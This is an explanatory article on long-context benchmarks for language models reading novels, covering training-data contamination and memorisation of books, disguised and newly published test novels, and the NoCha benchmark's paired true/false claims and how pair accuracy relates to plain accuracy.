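Reading the book raised GPT-4's score by 10.9 points on multiple choice and 12.6 on free answers. For Claude 2.1, which had a 200,000-token context window, the gains were 15.1 and 23.7. (The paper prints slightly different gains, which don't match its own scores.) A model can't gain points by reading if it already knows the answer, so on famous books the test has little room to measure what reading adds. GPT-4's smaller gains therefore don't show that it reads badly.

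The models were also bad at quoting supporting passages. When asked for the sentences that supported their answers, GPT-4 scored an average of 32 out of 100 and Claude 2.1 scored 25. We'd expect low scores if many of the answers came from memory, but the scores aren't strong evidence of that, because the models may also have failed to follow the required format after such a long input.

### How a model comes to know a novel

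A model's training data may contain the novel itself, sometimes in many copies. It may also contain plot summaries, study guides, reviews, literary criticism and pages of favourite quotations. These sources help with different questions. A study guide will probably explain who Jean Valjean is, but it's unlikely to give the number of candles. Wang and colleagues suggest that models miss such details partly because films, fan fiction and reviews leave them out, so the training data repeats the main plot far more often than the details.

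*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to test whether a model knows a book without access to the model's training data. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, removed that name, and asked the model to fill it in. In one passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses someone for not giving her a short biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate", though nothing in the passage identifies her. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and scored 0%. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would score 0.6%.

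The test used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter novel, 62% from *Pride and Prejudice* and 54% from *Anne of Green Gables*, which is also in NovelQA. These books were exceptions, as the average was 24% for both novels published before 1923 and science fiction and fantasy, 3% for bestsellers, and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

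GPT-4's scores were higher for books quoted more often on the web. The rank correlation between a book's score and the number of Google results for phrases from it was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Passages from copyrighted books often appeared on sites with study notes and quizzes, such as Course Hero, Quizlet and LitCharts, and on the review site Goodreads. So a model could learn much of a novel's text even if its developer had removed every complete copy from the training data.

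More recently, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a book's exact wording a model can reproduce. The researchers gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this along the full length of 200 books with 14 open models. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time, so a high probability is strong evidence of memorisation.

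Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested on NovelQA, had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the first chapter, it could produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes this as an extreme case. Commercial models vary just as widely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4% and 96% of the same Harry Potter book from four 2025 models, but in most of their experiments with copyrighted books they recovered 10% or less of the text.

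These figures understate how much models have learned about novels, because a model doesn't need a book's exact words to answer a question about its plot. The name-guessing test comes a little closer to measuring this knowledge, but it also misses what a model learned only from essays about a novel.

### Disguising the books

One remedy is to change a famous novel until the model no longer recognises it. For *∞Bench* (also written InfiniteBench), Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of main characters and other prominent names with unrelated ones, in both the novels and the questions. They found their novels through SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, which publish study guides, so models were especially likely to know them.

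Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered novels, and it still recognised the originals and identified which names had changed. This is unsurprising, because in *Speak, Memory* GPT-4 could identify the missing character in many passages whose only name had been removed. Renaming also leaves the plot, the style and most of the wording intact.

Renaming could make memory less useful for answering questions even when the model recognises the book, because the model has to match the man now called Peter to Heathcliff. Testers could measure this by asking the questions without the text, once with the new names and once with the originals, and comparing the scores.

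*XL²Bench* (2024) uses language models to translate novels between English and Chinese, replaces places and times as well as names, and joins texts together. Translation removes the exact wording, which should stop a model from continuing a memorised sentence. But translation keeps the plot, and machine-translating a whole novel may introduce errors that make correct answers wrong.

### Removing questions that models can already answer

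Another remedy is to keep the famous books and remove the questions that models answer correctly without them. In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) applied this filter to a benchmark of long case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. They had three models attempt all 1,604 questions without the files, then removed the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models got right.

No model could have remembered these newly generated case files, so the 190 questions must have been answerable through guessing, general knowledge or giveaway wording. The filter is useful even when contamination is impossible, but the number of questions it removes doesn't measure contamination.

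The two-out-of-three rule also makes mistakes in both directions. Imagine that three models guess blindly on questions with four options. At least two will be right on 10 of every 64 questions, so the filter will remove about 16% of the questions although no model knows anything. Now imagine that one model really remembers the answer and the other two guess. Both of the others will be wrong 56% of the time (0.75²), and the question will stay in the test. (*RECON* used several answer formats and let models decline to answer, so these exact figures don't apply to it.)

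Filtering out just the questions that GPT-4 answered correctly without the text would remove 61% of NovelQA's multiple-choice questions. Many of the remaining questions would probably be about counts and obscure details, because summaries and essays leave those out. The filtered test would be less contaminated, but it would also be a weaker measure of whether a model can follow a plot or understand a character. Newer models may also have memorized details that the models used for filtering hadn't, so testers would have to repeat the filtering.

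### Memories that only the text brings back

Closed-book controls have become common, and DetectiveQA, NovelHopQA and PRELUDE all have them. But Karpinska and colleagues argue that a model that fails such a control can still benefit from having seen the book in training, because even an imperfect memory can influence its answers.

The novel's text may help a model recall scenes that the question alone doesn't bring to mind. A few opening words were enough for Llama 3.1 70B to recall an entire novel. A model that remembers the outline of a plot may also know where to look for an answer, and it may find familiar prose easier to process.

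The direct evidence for this is mixed. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 250-word passages from books and asked when each book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. Memory helped here, but a model can answer this question by recognising the book and recalling its publication date.

They then asked how much time passes in the passage, which requires reading it. GPT-4's estimates correlated with human ones at 0.50 for the best-known tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth. This difference wasn't statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths (0.47 and 0.46).

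GPT-4's short context window provides another rough test of whether reading the first half of a novel helps a model recall the second half. On questions whose evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 59.2% on multiple choice and 32.0% on free answers, with about three quarters of that evidence cut off from its input. If the first half had helped, these scores should have been well above the closed-book scores of 60.9% and 34.3%, but they were slightly below them. This is evidence against a large effect, at least for GPT-4, but it isn't conclusive, because the closed-book scores cover all the questions, and late scenes may be harder to remember than early ones.

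A better experiment would delete only the gold evidence from a famous novel. If a model still answered more questions correctly than in the closed-book run, either the surrounding text had helped it remember or the deleted passages weren't the only evidence. Testers could tell these explanations apart by repeating the experiment with a novel that the model couldn't know.

### New and unpublished books

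The safest solution is to use a novel that didn't exist when the model's training data was collected. Karpinska and colleagues recommend this, and it's why most of NoCha's books date from 2023 and 2024. Some of their question writers had advance copies and could start before publication. A new novel has no study guides or decades of criticism, and it doesn't need to be disguised. But if it's a sequel, the model may already know the characters from earlier books.

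Using new novels protects a benchmark only until the next model with more recent training data. Reviews and plot summaries start to appear around publication, so a model may learn the ending even if the novel never enters its training data. By late 2026 NoCha's novels are two to three years old, and a developer that trained on web pages from 2025 could easily have included discussions of them. Outsiders usually can't check, because many developers don't disclose what they train on.

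Keeping the questions and answers secret, as NoCha does for most of its data, prevents models from memorising the answers but not the book. An unpublished manuscript would prevent both while it stayed private, but someone has to write it, and a novel that no publisher has accepted may not be typical. Obscure published novels are a more practical compromise, since GPT-4's name-guessing scores suggest that it knew very little of the text of most books outside the classics and popular fantasy.

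Constantly replacing the books is also time-consuming. Karpinska and colleagues estimate that an average book takes at least eight to ten hours to read. New books make it harder to compare models over time. If a 2026 model scores ten points higher on new novels than a 2024 model did on old ones, the new model may be better, or the new questions may be easier. To find out, testers have to run the old model on the new books, which is possible only if its developer still makes it available.

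## NoCha: true and false claims about recently published novels

NoCha avoids most of the contamination that makes NovelQA hard to interpret. Of its 67 books, 63 appeared in 2023 or 2024, and only four are classics. Karpinska and colleagues give a model the whole text of a book and ask it whether a one-sentence claim about the book is true. Each true claim forms a minimal pair with a false claim about the same event or character, which differs only in the false detail. The model gets credit only if it labels both correctly.

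### How readers wrote the claims

Like NovelQA's makers, Karpinska and colleagues looked for people who had already read suitable books. Paying people to read the 67 novels would have cost about $10,000, even at the project's lowest hourly rate. The team found 23 readers, 18 of them through the freelancing site Upwork, and let them name the recent novels they knew. The list is mostly popular fiction, with many thrillers, mysteries, romances and fantasy novels.

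For each pair, a reader first wrote a true claim and then a false one about the same part of the book. The false claim had to be clearly false as a whole but contain some truth, and the guidelines discouraged swapping in a random name. In one example from the guidelines, the false claim is that Martha marries Jonathan Strong despite her romantic ties with Patrick. She does marry Jonathan, but the romance with Patrick starts later.

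Readers practised by writing true counterparts to false claims that language models had generated, and the good pairs went into the benchmark. About 30% of the pairs therefore contain one model-written claim. This is a small weakness, since Karpinska and colleagues warn that model-written test items may be easier for models from the same family.

The readers wrote six to ten pairs an hour. They wrote about 15 per book, after which good pairs became hard to find. Two of the researchers each spent about 160 hours discussing and checking the claims. As a further check, other people who had read six of the books labelled 152 claims and agreed with the original label on 148. The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, about as much as NovelQA's 2,305 questions.

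### A pair from *The Tainted Cup*

The NoCha website gives an example from *The Tainted Cup*, a 2024 fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills as an Apoth, can't work out what type of portal the "reagents key" from Rona's wooden chest opens. The false claim is that her skills allow her to work this out. The reader who wrote the pair explained that Nusis fails because the object is actually the cure for dappleglass poisoning.

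A model has to determine from the novel what an Apoth and a reagents key are, connect the key with Rona's chest, and identify how Nusis's attempt ended. But it may not need the twist that the key was a cure, because a passage showing that Nusis failed would be enough to label both claims correctly.

The model judges each claim in a pair in a separate run, so it can't compare the two and pick the more likely one. Karpinska and colleagues describe a model that rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key hadn't come from Rona's chest. It didn't make this objection to the false claim, which mentions the same chest. It labelled the false claim correctly, but it clearly hadn't established where the key came from.

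### Results from 2024

Karpinska and colleagues tested six commercial models and five open ones. These are the commercial models' scores:

| Model | Pairs correct (%) | Pairs labelled | Score on the 354 shared pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 617 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4 | 937 | 50.8 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 48.1 | 514 | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 937 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2 | 617 | 40.1 |
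| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 34.2 | 515 | 35.0 |

The models labelled different numbers of pairs because they didn't all process the same books. OpenAI's models had context windows of 128,000 tokens, too small for many of the longer novels. The Gemini models had room for every book but returned a "prohibited content" error on about half of the claims, probably because of copyright.

The last column covers only the pairs that all six models labelled. The ranking is the same, but GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The shared pairs may also be atypical, because which books they came from depended largely on Gemini's refusals.

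None of the open models reached the 25% expected from random guessing. The best, Cohere's Command R, scored 22.5%, and only with a simplified prompt. Some of these failures had little to do with reading. Gemma-10M often produced code instead of an answer, and a reply containing neither "true" nor "false" counted as wrong.

Command R and GPT-4 Turbo both did far better on tests with planted sentences. On the eight needle-in-a-haystack tests in RULER, Command R averaged 84.8% at 128,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 89.6%. The RULER scores for GPT-4 Turbo came from an earlier version of the model, so the comparison isn't exact. The length of the novels explains only part of the gap. When GPT-4 Turbo received single short stories of about 8,500 tokens, it still labelled only 50.7% of the pairs correctly.

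### Evidence scope, genre and length

To find out what made pairs hard, Karpinska and colleagues had readers sort 121 pairs from eight books into three groups by the scope of the evidence needed to judge them. Pairs in the first group needed only one or two sentences, those in the second needed a passage of up to three or four paragraphs, and those in the third needed evidence scattered through the book. If the two claims in a pair needed different amounts of text, the pair went into the broader group.

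| Evidence scope | Pairs | All six models (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Gemini Pro 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 46.2 | 92.3 |
| One passage | 48 | 47.6 | 64.7 | 26.5 | 50.0 |
| Scattered through the book | 58 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 43.5 |

On average, the models did worse when a pair required more of the book. But the sentence group has only 15 pairs, and not every model follows the pattern. GPT-4o did slightly better on passages than on sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on sentences and on scattered evidence. Without Gemini Pro, the gap between sentences and scattered evidence shrinks from 18 points to 12.

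The paper describes the third group as requiring "global reasoning over the full book", but the instructions that the readers followed were less strict. Two distant passages could be enough to put a pair in this group, so the 48% of NoCha pairs that fall into it may not all require a grasp of the whole novel.

Genre made a similar difference. The six models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction (realistic books set before the Second World War), 46.8% on realistic books set later, and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely on general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, but can learn the rules of an invented world only from the text. The *Tainted Cup* pair fits this explanation.

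Other explanations are possible. The speculative novels were the longest, averaging 148,000 tokens, although the historical books were longer than the contemporary ones and still easier. The historical group also has only 67 pairs, and by the researchers' definition it should include classics such as *Little Women*. Models may remember those books, although memory didn't help consistently. GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 pairs on *The Great Gatsby* right, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.9% on the classics it was tested on.

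There is little sign that exposure to the new books in training affected the scores. A model that had learned about the 2023 novels in training should do better on them than on the 2024 ones. GPT-4o scored about three points higher on the 2023 novels, but Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro did slightly better on the 2024 ones.

Longer novels weren't clearly harder either. For all six commercial models, the correlation between book length and score was close to zero. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because nearly all of the books are long and the claims differ from book to book. A fairer test would keep the claims the same and change only the amount of text.

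### The same claims with less text

Karpinska and colleagues ran such a test on four collections, three of short stories and one of essays. Each claim concerned a single story, and the model received either that story alone or the whole collection of roughly 80,000 to 130,000 tokens. All six models handled 25 of the pairs in both conditions:

| Model | Only the story (%) | Whole collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
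| GPT-4o | 72 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72 | 32 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 64 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56 | 44 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 48 | 48 |

The surrounding stories lowered five of the six scores, even though they contain nothing needed to judge the claims. Each pair counts for four points here, so Gemini Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost only two pairs. Claude 3 Opus's drop is more convincing because it also appears in a larger set of 69 pairs, where its score fell from 63.8% to 37.7%.

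Even when given only the story, no model got more than 72% of the pairs right, so the claims were difficult even without a long text. Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen-2-72B, two open models with context windows too short for most novels, scored 64% on the single stories. This suggests that some open models of the time could judge such claims reasonably well when the text was short.

If irrelevant text hurts performance, using a search step to remove most of it might help. Karpinska and colleagues tried this with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. They cut each book into excerpts of about 285 words and gave the highest-ranked ones to GPT-4o. The model scored 28.2% with five excerpts, 44.1% with 25, and 49.7% with 50.

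GPT-4o matched Claude 3 Opus reading whole books when it was given only fifty excerpts per book, found by search and averaging 17% of the text. On the pairs common to both setups, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the full book and 51.0% with the excerpts. Using excerpts also let it handle novels too long for its context window. On the 64 pairs about books of more than 180,000 tokens, it scored 68.8%, its best excerpt-based result for any book length, so the claims about the longest books may have been easier.

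How much search helped depended on how widely the evidence was spread. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs right, 45.8% of the passage-level pairs and 41.4% of the pairs with scattered evidence. The excerpts were sorted by search rank rather than story order, which makes it harder to follow how events connect. Word matching may also miss a decisive scene, such as the card game in the locked-desk mystery.

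### Right labels with wrong explanations

The models had to explain each decision in a paragraph before giving the label. Three of the researchers checked 293 explanations that came with correct labels, all for novels they had read themselves. Many contained errors:

| Model | Explanations checked | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 21.7 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 46 | 28.3 |
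| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 45.0 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 41 | 65.9 |

In some of the errors, the model missed the point of the claim. One false claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* calls Owen Poole the cousin of a man named Trey, when he is the cousin of the heroine, Sonya. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected the claim, but it accepted that Owen was Trey's cousin and objected instead that Owen wasn't really trying to solve the mystery.

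In another case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who helped a woman named Grace dispose of a body, but it supported its answer with a quotation that isn't in the book. Other mistakes matter less. For example, Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim about two characters who had the same dream, but it confused their rescue with a later one.

These explanations may not show how a model reached its answer. Explaining first made little difference to accuracy in a pilot with 176 pairs, where GPT-4o scored 50.0% with an explanation and 49.4% with only a label, and Claude 3 Opus scored 39.8% both ways. In the main test, Claude 3 Opus often seemed to answer before giving reasons, as 68.4% of its explanations contained "true" or "false" in the first sentence. A faulty explanation still gives reason to doubt that the model understood the passage, but the model could also have judged the claim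 soundly and justified its answer poorly.

### Claims that careful readers might dispute

Some of the labels counted as wrong are debatable too. One claim about *Inheritance*, labelled true, mentions "the benevolent ghost of Clover", Sonya's grandmother. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the novel never says outright that Clover is entirely benevolent. Karpinska and colleagues count this as a mistake, since Clover plays music to cheer Sonya up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Most readers would probably agree, but the model was told to answer "false" if any part of the claim was false, and it applied that instruction too strictly rather than misunderstanding Clover.

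A claim about Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child, looks similar but is a better test. Gemini Pro rejected it on the grounds that the text never makes clear who the father was. Much later in the book, however, John tells Annie, the daughter of Emily's baby, that he is her grandfather. The model failed to connect two distant parts of the story, which is the kind of error NoCha should detect.

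The researchers tried to remove subjective claims, and the close agreement between readers suggests that few remain. But a model's score still depends partly on how it treats what a novel implies but never states.

### Later scores on the private set

Karpinska and colleagues keep the claims about the 63 recent books private, partly because the books are under copyright. Only the 63 pairs about the four classics are public. The 2024 scores include both sets, but leaving out the classics lowers GPT-4o's score by only half a point, to 55.3%.

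In November 2024, the NoCha team added 164 pairs about 13 more books, according to the project's leaderboard page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. From each model family, they retested only the latest model that had beaten chance on the original pairs. The new pairs may be harder because the team had begun to put more emphasis on reasoning over long stretches of text and to work only with its best claim writers.

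*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score as of February 2025, at 67.4%. GPT-4o scored almost 12 points lower, though it isn't clear whether o1-preview's score includes the new pairs. Since o1-preview came out in September 2024, its score is no guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. Outsiders can't test newer models themselves because they don't have the private claims. They depend on the NoCha team, which paid about $8,000 to run the commercial models in 2024.

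Pham and colleagues also tested whether training on similar claims helps. They had language models outline every chapter of 479 Project Gutenberg books and write a short summary of each book. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used these to write pairs of true and false claims, along with reasoning that cited the relevant chapters. In a sample, 83% of the claims Claude wrote from the outlines were free of errors, compared with 27% of those it wrote directly from the full text.

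They trained three small open models on 16,000 of these claims, and Karpinska ran the trained models on NoCha:

| Model | NoCha before training (%) | NoCha after (%) | CLIPPER's own test before (%) | CLIPPER's own test after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 | 32.4 | 51.0 | 73.9 |
| ProLong 8B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 34.5 | 75.0 |

The NoCha scores of Llama and ProLong nearly doubled, but both started well below chance, so a good part of their improvement may not reflect better reading. All three models ended only about seven points above chance.

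On CLIPPER's own test, the same models got about three quarters of the pairs right. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference to where the claims came from. CLIPPER's claims are about events important enough for a model to include in an outline, while NoCha's readers often chose details that an outline would leave out. NarrativeQA's questions have the same limitation as CLIPPER's claims.

### The public sample

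The public pairs cover *The Great Gatsby*, *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, which models are likely to know well. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says language models have "largely conquered" this sample, citing GPT-4o, which labelled 80.2% of the claims correctly without being given the books. This figure isn't comparable with the pair scores above because it counts single claims, for which guessing gets 50% right.

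GPT-4o did worse, at 73.8%, when it received 20 retrieved passages from the book. A high score on the public sample is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the book. Models also still score slightly below the 97% accuracy that Yu and colleagues report for humans on the sample.

Yu and colleagues also argue that NoCha's claims resemble summaries of the story, so a model can judge them without attending to details. To test this, they gave GPT-4o either original passages or summaries of passages, with the same limit on total length. It scored 68.3% with the originals and 73.8% with the summaries. The difference is only seven of the 126 public claims, all of which concern classics whose plots GPT-4o may already have known. The CLIPPER results suggest that this shortcut works less well on the private claims, because training on claims drawn from outlines helped much less on NoCha than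 on CLIPPER's own test.

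## What scoring claims in pairs shows that plain accuracy hides

In NoCha, a model sometimes accepts both the true and the false claim in a pair. The narrator of Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* hints early on at how the first victim will die. One model that Karpinska and colleagues tested accepted the true claim and cited the early hints. When it judged the false claim, it accepted that too and wrote that there were no such hints. The model gets half marks for these two answers under plain accuracy but none under pair accuracy.

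GPT-4o labelled 76.7% of single claims correctly but got both claims right in only 55.8% of pairs, and Karpinska and colleagues call the higher figure misleading. We can work out from their published counts how much of the 21-point gap is a weakness that plain accuracy hides and how much is just a change of scale.

### Contrast sets

Earlier work on short texts introduced the idea of giving credit only when a model gets every item in a group of similar items right. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, worried about accidental patterns in test data. In one widely used test of whether a second sentence follows from a first, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in items where the second sentence did follow. A model could score well by learning such patterns.

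Gardner and colleagues proposed that a test's makers slightly edit some of its items, usually so that the right answer changes. In one item, the model has to decide whether two photographs fit the statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one image. The edited versions change the dogs to cats, or two dogs to three. Most of the wording stays the same, so a cue in the shared words can't point to the right answer every time. The original and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is "consistent" on the set only if it gets every item right. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items.

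Each NoCha pair is a contrast set of two claims. Karpinska and colleagues also drew on the minimal pairs used to test grammar and translation scoring. Pairing also let checkers compare each false claim with its true counterpart and notice when the false one was arguably true.

### Four outcomes for each pair

A model can label a pair in four ways. It can get both claims right, call both true, call both false, or get them exactly backwards. For GPT-4o, the published counts cover 617 pairs. It got 478 of the true claims right, 468 of the false claims and 344 whole pairs. The rest is subtraction:

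- It called both claims true in 478 − 344 = 134 pairs.
- It called both claims false in 468 − 344 = 124 pairs.
- It reversed the labels in the remaining 617 − 344 − 134 − 124 = 15 pairs.

The general rule follows from counting mistakes. Let *a* be the accuracy on true claims, *b* the accuracy on false claims and *r* the share of pairs that the model reversed. The true claim is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of the pairs, and the false claim in a share 1 − *b*. Adding these counts the reversed pairs twice, so the share of pairs with any mistake is (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) − *r*. All other pairs are right:

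pair accuracy = *a* + *b* − 1 + *r*

For GPT-4o this is 0.775 + 0.759 − 1 + 0.024, or 0.558.

Pair accuracy is at least *a* + *b* − 1, because *r* can't be negative, and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, because a correct pair needs both labels to be right. GPT-4o's pair accuracy therefore had to lie between 53.3% and 75.9%, and it was close to the bottom of that range. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proves the same limits and shows that every value between them is possible, so accuracy on single claims is not enough to calculate the pair score.

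The subtraction assumes that every claim received a label. NoCha counts a missing label as wrong, so the subtraction treats it as if the model had chosen the wrong label. This makes little difference for the commercial models, which nearly always gave a label, but it matters a lot for Gemma-10M, which often gave none. The subtraction gives Gemma 560 "reversed" pairs out of 1,001, many of which it probably never labelled.

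### Which way the models lean

Here are the four outcomes for all six commercial models, which date from 2024:

| Model | Both right | Both called true | Both called false | Reversed | Plain accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 344 | 134 | 124 | 15 | 76.7 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 463 | 307 | 143 | 24 | 73.4 | 49.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 247 | 60 | 184 | 23 | 71.7 | 48.1 |
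| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 384 | 134 | 398 | 21 | 69.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 248 | 105 | 238 | 26 | 68.0 | 40.2 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 176 | 90 | 226 | 23 | 64.9 | 34.2 |

(Gemini Pro labelled one false claim without its partner, so its counts may be off by one.)

Most failures came from labeling both claims in a pair true or both false. Only GPT-4o made these two errors about equally often. Claude 3 Opus tended to label claims true, while the other four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the same company, tended to label them false.

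The wording of the prompt can also change whether a model leans toward answering "true" or "false". Karpinska and colleagues tested Cohere's open model Command R+ with the full prompt, which asks for an explanation, and a shorter one that asks only for a label. It judged 58.7% of true claims and 49.2% of false claims correctly with the full prompt, compared with 34.6% and 75.3% with the shorter one. The same change had the opposite effect on the smaller Command R, raising its accuracy on true claims and lowering it on false ones.

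GPT-4o leaned most strongly towards "false" in the retrieval setting, where it was instructed to judge each claim from the excerpts it received. With few excerpts, the evidence for a true claim is often missing, so the model tends to reject the claim.

| Excerpts given to GPT-4o | Both right | Both called true | Both called false | Reversed | Plain accuracy (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
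| 5 | 282 | 55 | 619 | 45 | 61.8 | 28.2 |
| 25 | 441 | 135 | 377 | 48 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| 50 | 497 | 161 | 300 | 43 | 72.7 | 49.7 |

With five excerpts, GPT-4o correctly labeled 901 of the 1,001 false claims, but it also rejected 664 of the true ones. In 619 pairs it called both claims false, so most of its correct answers on false claims don't show that it noticed the false detail. With more excerpts, accuracy on false claims fell from 90.0% to 79.6%, while accuracy on true claims rose from 33.7% to 65.7%. Someone who tested only false claims would conclude that the model did best with the least text.

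### What guessing earns

Suppose a model knows nothing about the book and calls each claim true with probability *q*, independently of the other claim. It gets the true claim right with probability *q* and the false one with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected pair accuracy is

*q*(1 − *q*)

This pair accuracy is highest when *q* is one half, at the 25% usually quoted as chance. It falls to 16% when *q* is 0.8, and to 0 when the model always gives the same label. Expected plain accuracy is 50% in every case.

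So blind guessing can be expected to score at most 25%, and a model can easily score less. A score below 25% usually means that the model gives both claims in a pair the same label. It doesn't mean that the model has learned the opposite of the truth.

The same pattern appears when models check clinical notes for errors. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 open models pairs of notes that were identical except for one sentence, which was correct in one note and wrong in the other. The models judged each note separately. Thirteen of the 15 judged both notes correctly in less than 25% of pairs on average. The lowest scorer, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and it got 4.6% of the pairs right.

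A model can also score below 25% on pairs without strongly favoring "true" or "false" overall. In NoCha, Command R with the full prompt said "true" about 53% of the time, yet it got only 19.6% of the pairs right. It gave both claims the same label in 325 of 445 pairs, while independent coin flips would do so in about half. The two claims in a pair share characters, events and most of their words, so a model that responds to what they share and misses the detail that differs will label them alike.

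Command R still did better than guessing in the 120 pairs where it gave the two claims different labels. It got both labels right in 87 pairs and reversed them in 33, whereas guessing would give roughly equal numbers. If a model had learned the opposite of the truth, its reversed pairs would outnumber its correct ones.

Labelling similar claims alike also lowers better models' pair scores. If GPT-4o's mistakes on true and false claims were unrelated, it would get *a* × *b*, or 58.8%, of the pairs right, three points more than it did. All six commercial models scored below their own *a* × *b*. So did all 15 of Zhang and Beheshti's models on each of the four sets of notes, where pair accuracy averaged 73% of that product.

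### Mostly a change of scale

Reversals were rare for the commercial models, between 2.2% and 4.5% of pairs. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Plain accuracy is the average of *a* and *b*, so the rule for pairs can also be written as

pair accuracy = 2 × plain accuracy − 1 + *r*

When *r* is small and similar for every model, pair accuracy is nearly a rescaling of plain accuracy. The part of the formula without *r* is also the usual correction for guessing between two options. This correction lowers GPT-4o's plain accuracy from 76.7% to 53.3%, only 2.4 points below its pair score. Most of the 21-point gap between plain and pair accuracy is therefore predictable from the fact that guessing earns 50% on single claims, and doesn't reflect a hidden weakness.

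Reversals also give a rough idea of how many correct pairs were lucky. A guessing model is as likely to get a pair right as to reverse it, whatever its lean, since both have probability *q*(1 − *q*). If GPT-4o's 15 reversals were all bad guesses, then about 15 of its 344 correct pairs were probably good ones. (Some reversals could be genuine misreadings, in which case there were fewer lucky pairs.)

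The six commercial models rank in the same order on both measures. Pair accuracy spreads them further apart, but almost entirely because of the doubling. GPT-4o leads Gemini Flash by 21.6 points on pairs and 11.8 on single claims. The same rule can be used to estimate single-claim accuracy from a pair score. Pham and colleagues reported a pair score of 67.4% for o1-preview, the leader in early 2025. If o1-preview reversed no more than 5% of pairs, it labelled between 81% and 84% of single claims correctly.

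Pair scoring also doesn't always penalise a model for favouring one answer. A model that ignores the book and always says "false" falls from 50% under plain accuracy to 0 under pair scoring. But suppose two models each label 75% of single claims correctly and never get both claims in a pair wrong. If one labels three quarters of each kind of claim correctly, and the other labels every false claim but only half of the true ones correctly, both have a pair accuracy of 50%. A tester who wants to penalise the second model would do better with the method in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which takes the lower of a model's accuracies on true and false claims. The first model would then score 75% and the second 50%. On NoCha, this method would put GPT-4 Turbo (57.2%) ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (55.3%), though it would also give every model a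 higher score than pair accuracy does.

Scoring by pairs sometimes changes the ranking, mostly between models that are close together or barely better than guessing. With the shorter prompt, Command R+'s plain accuracy rose from 53.9% to 54.9%, but its pair accuracy fell from 17.3% to 13.7%. GPT-4o with 50 excerpts scored slightly below Claude 3 Opus with full books on single claims and slightly above it on pairs, but the two runs covered different sets of books.

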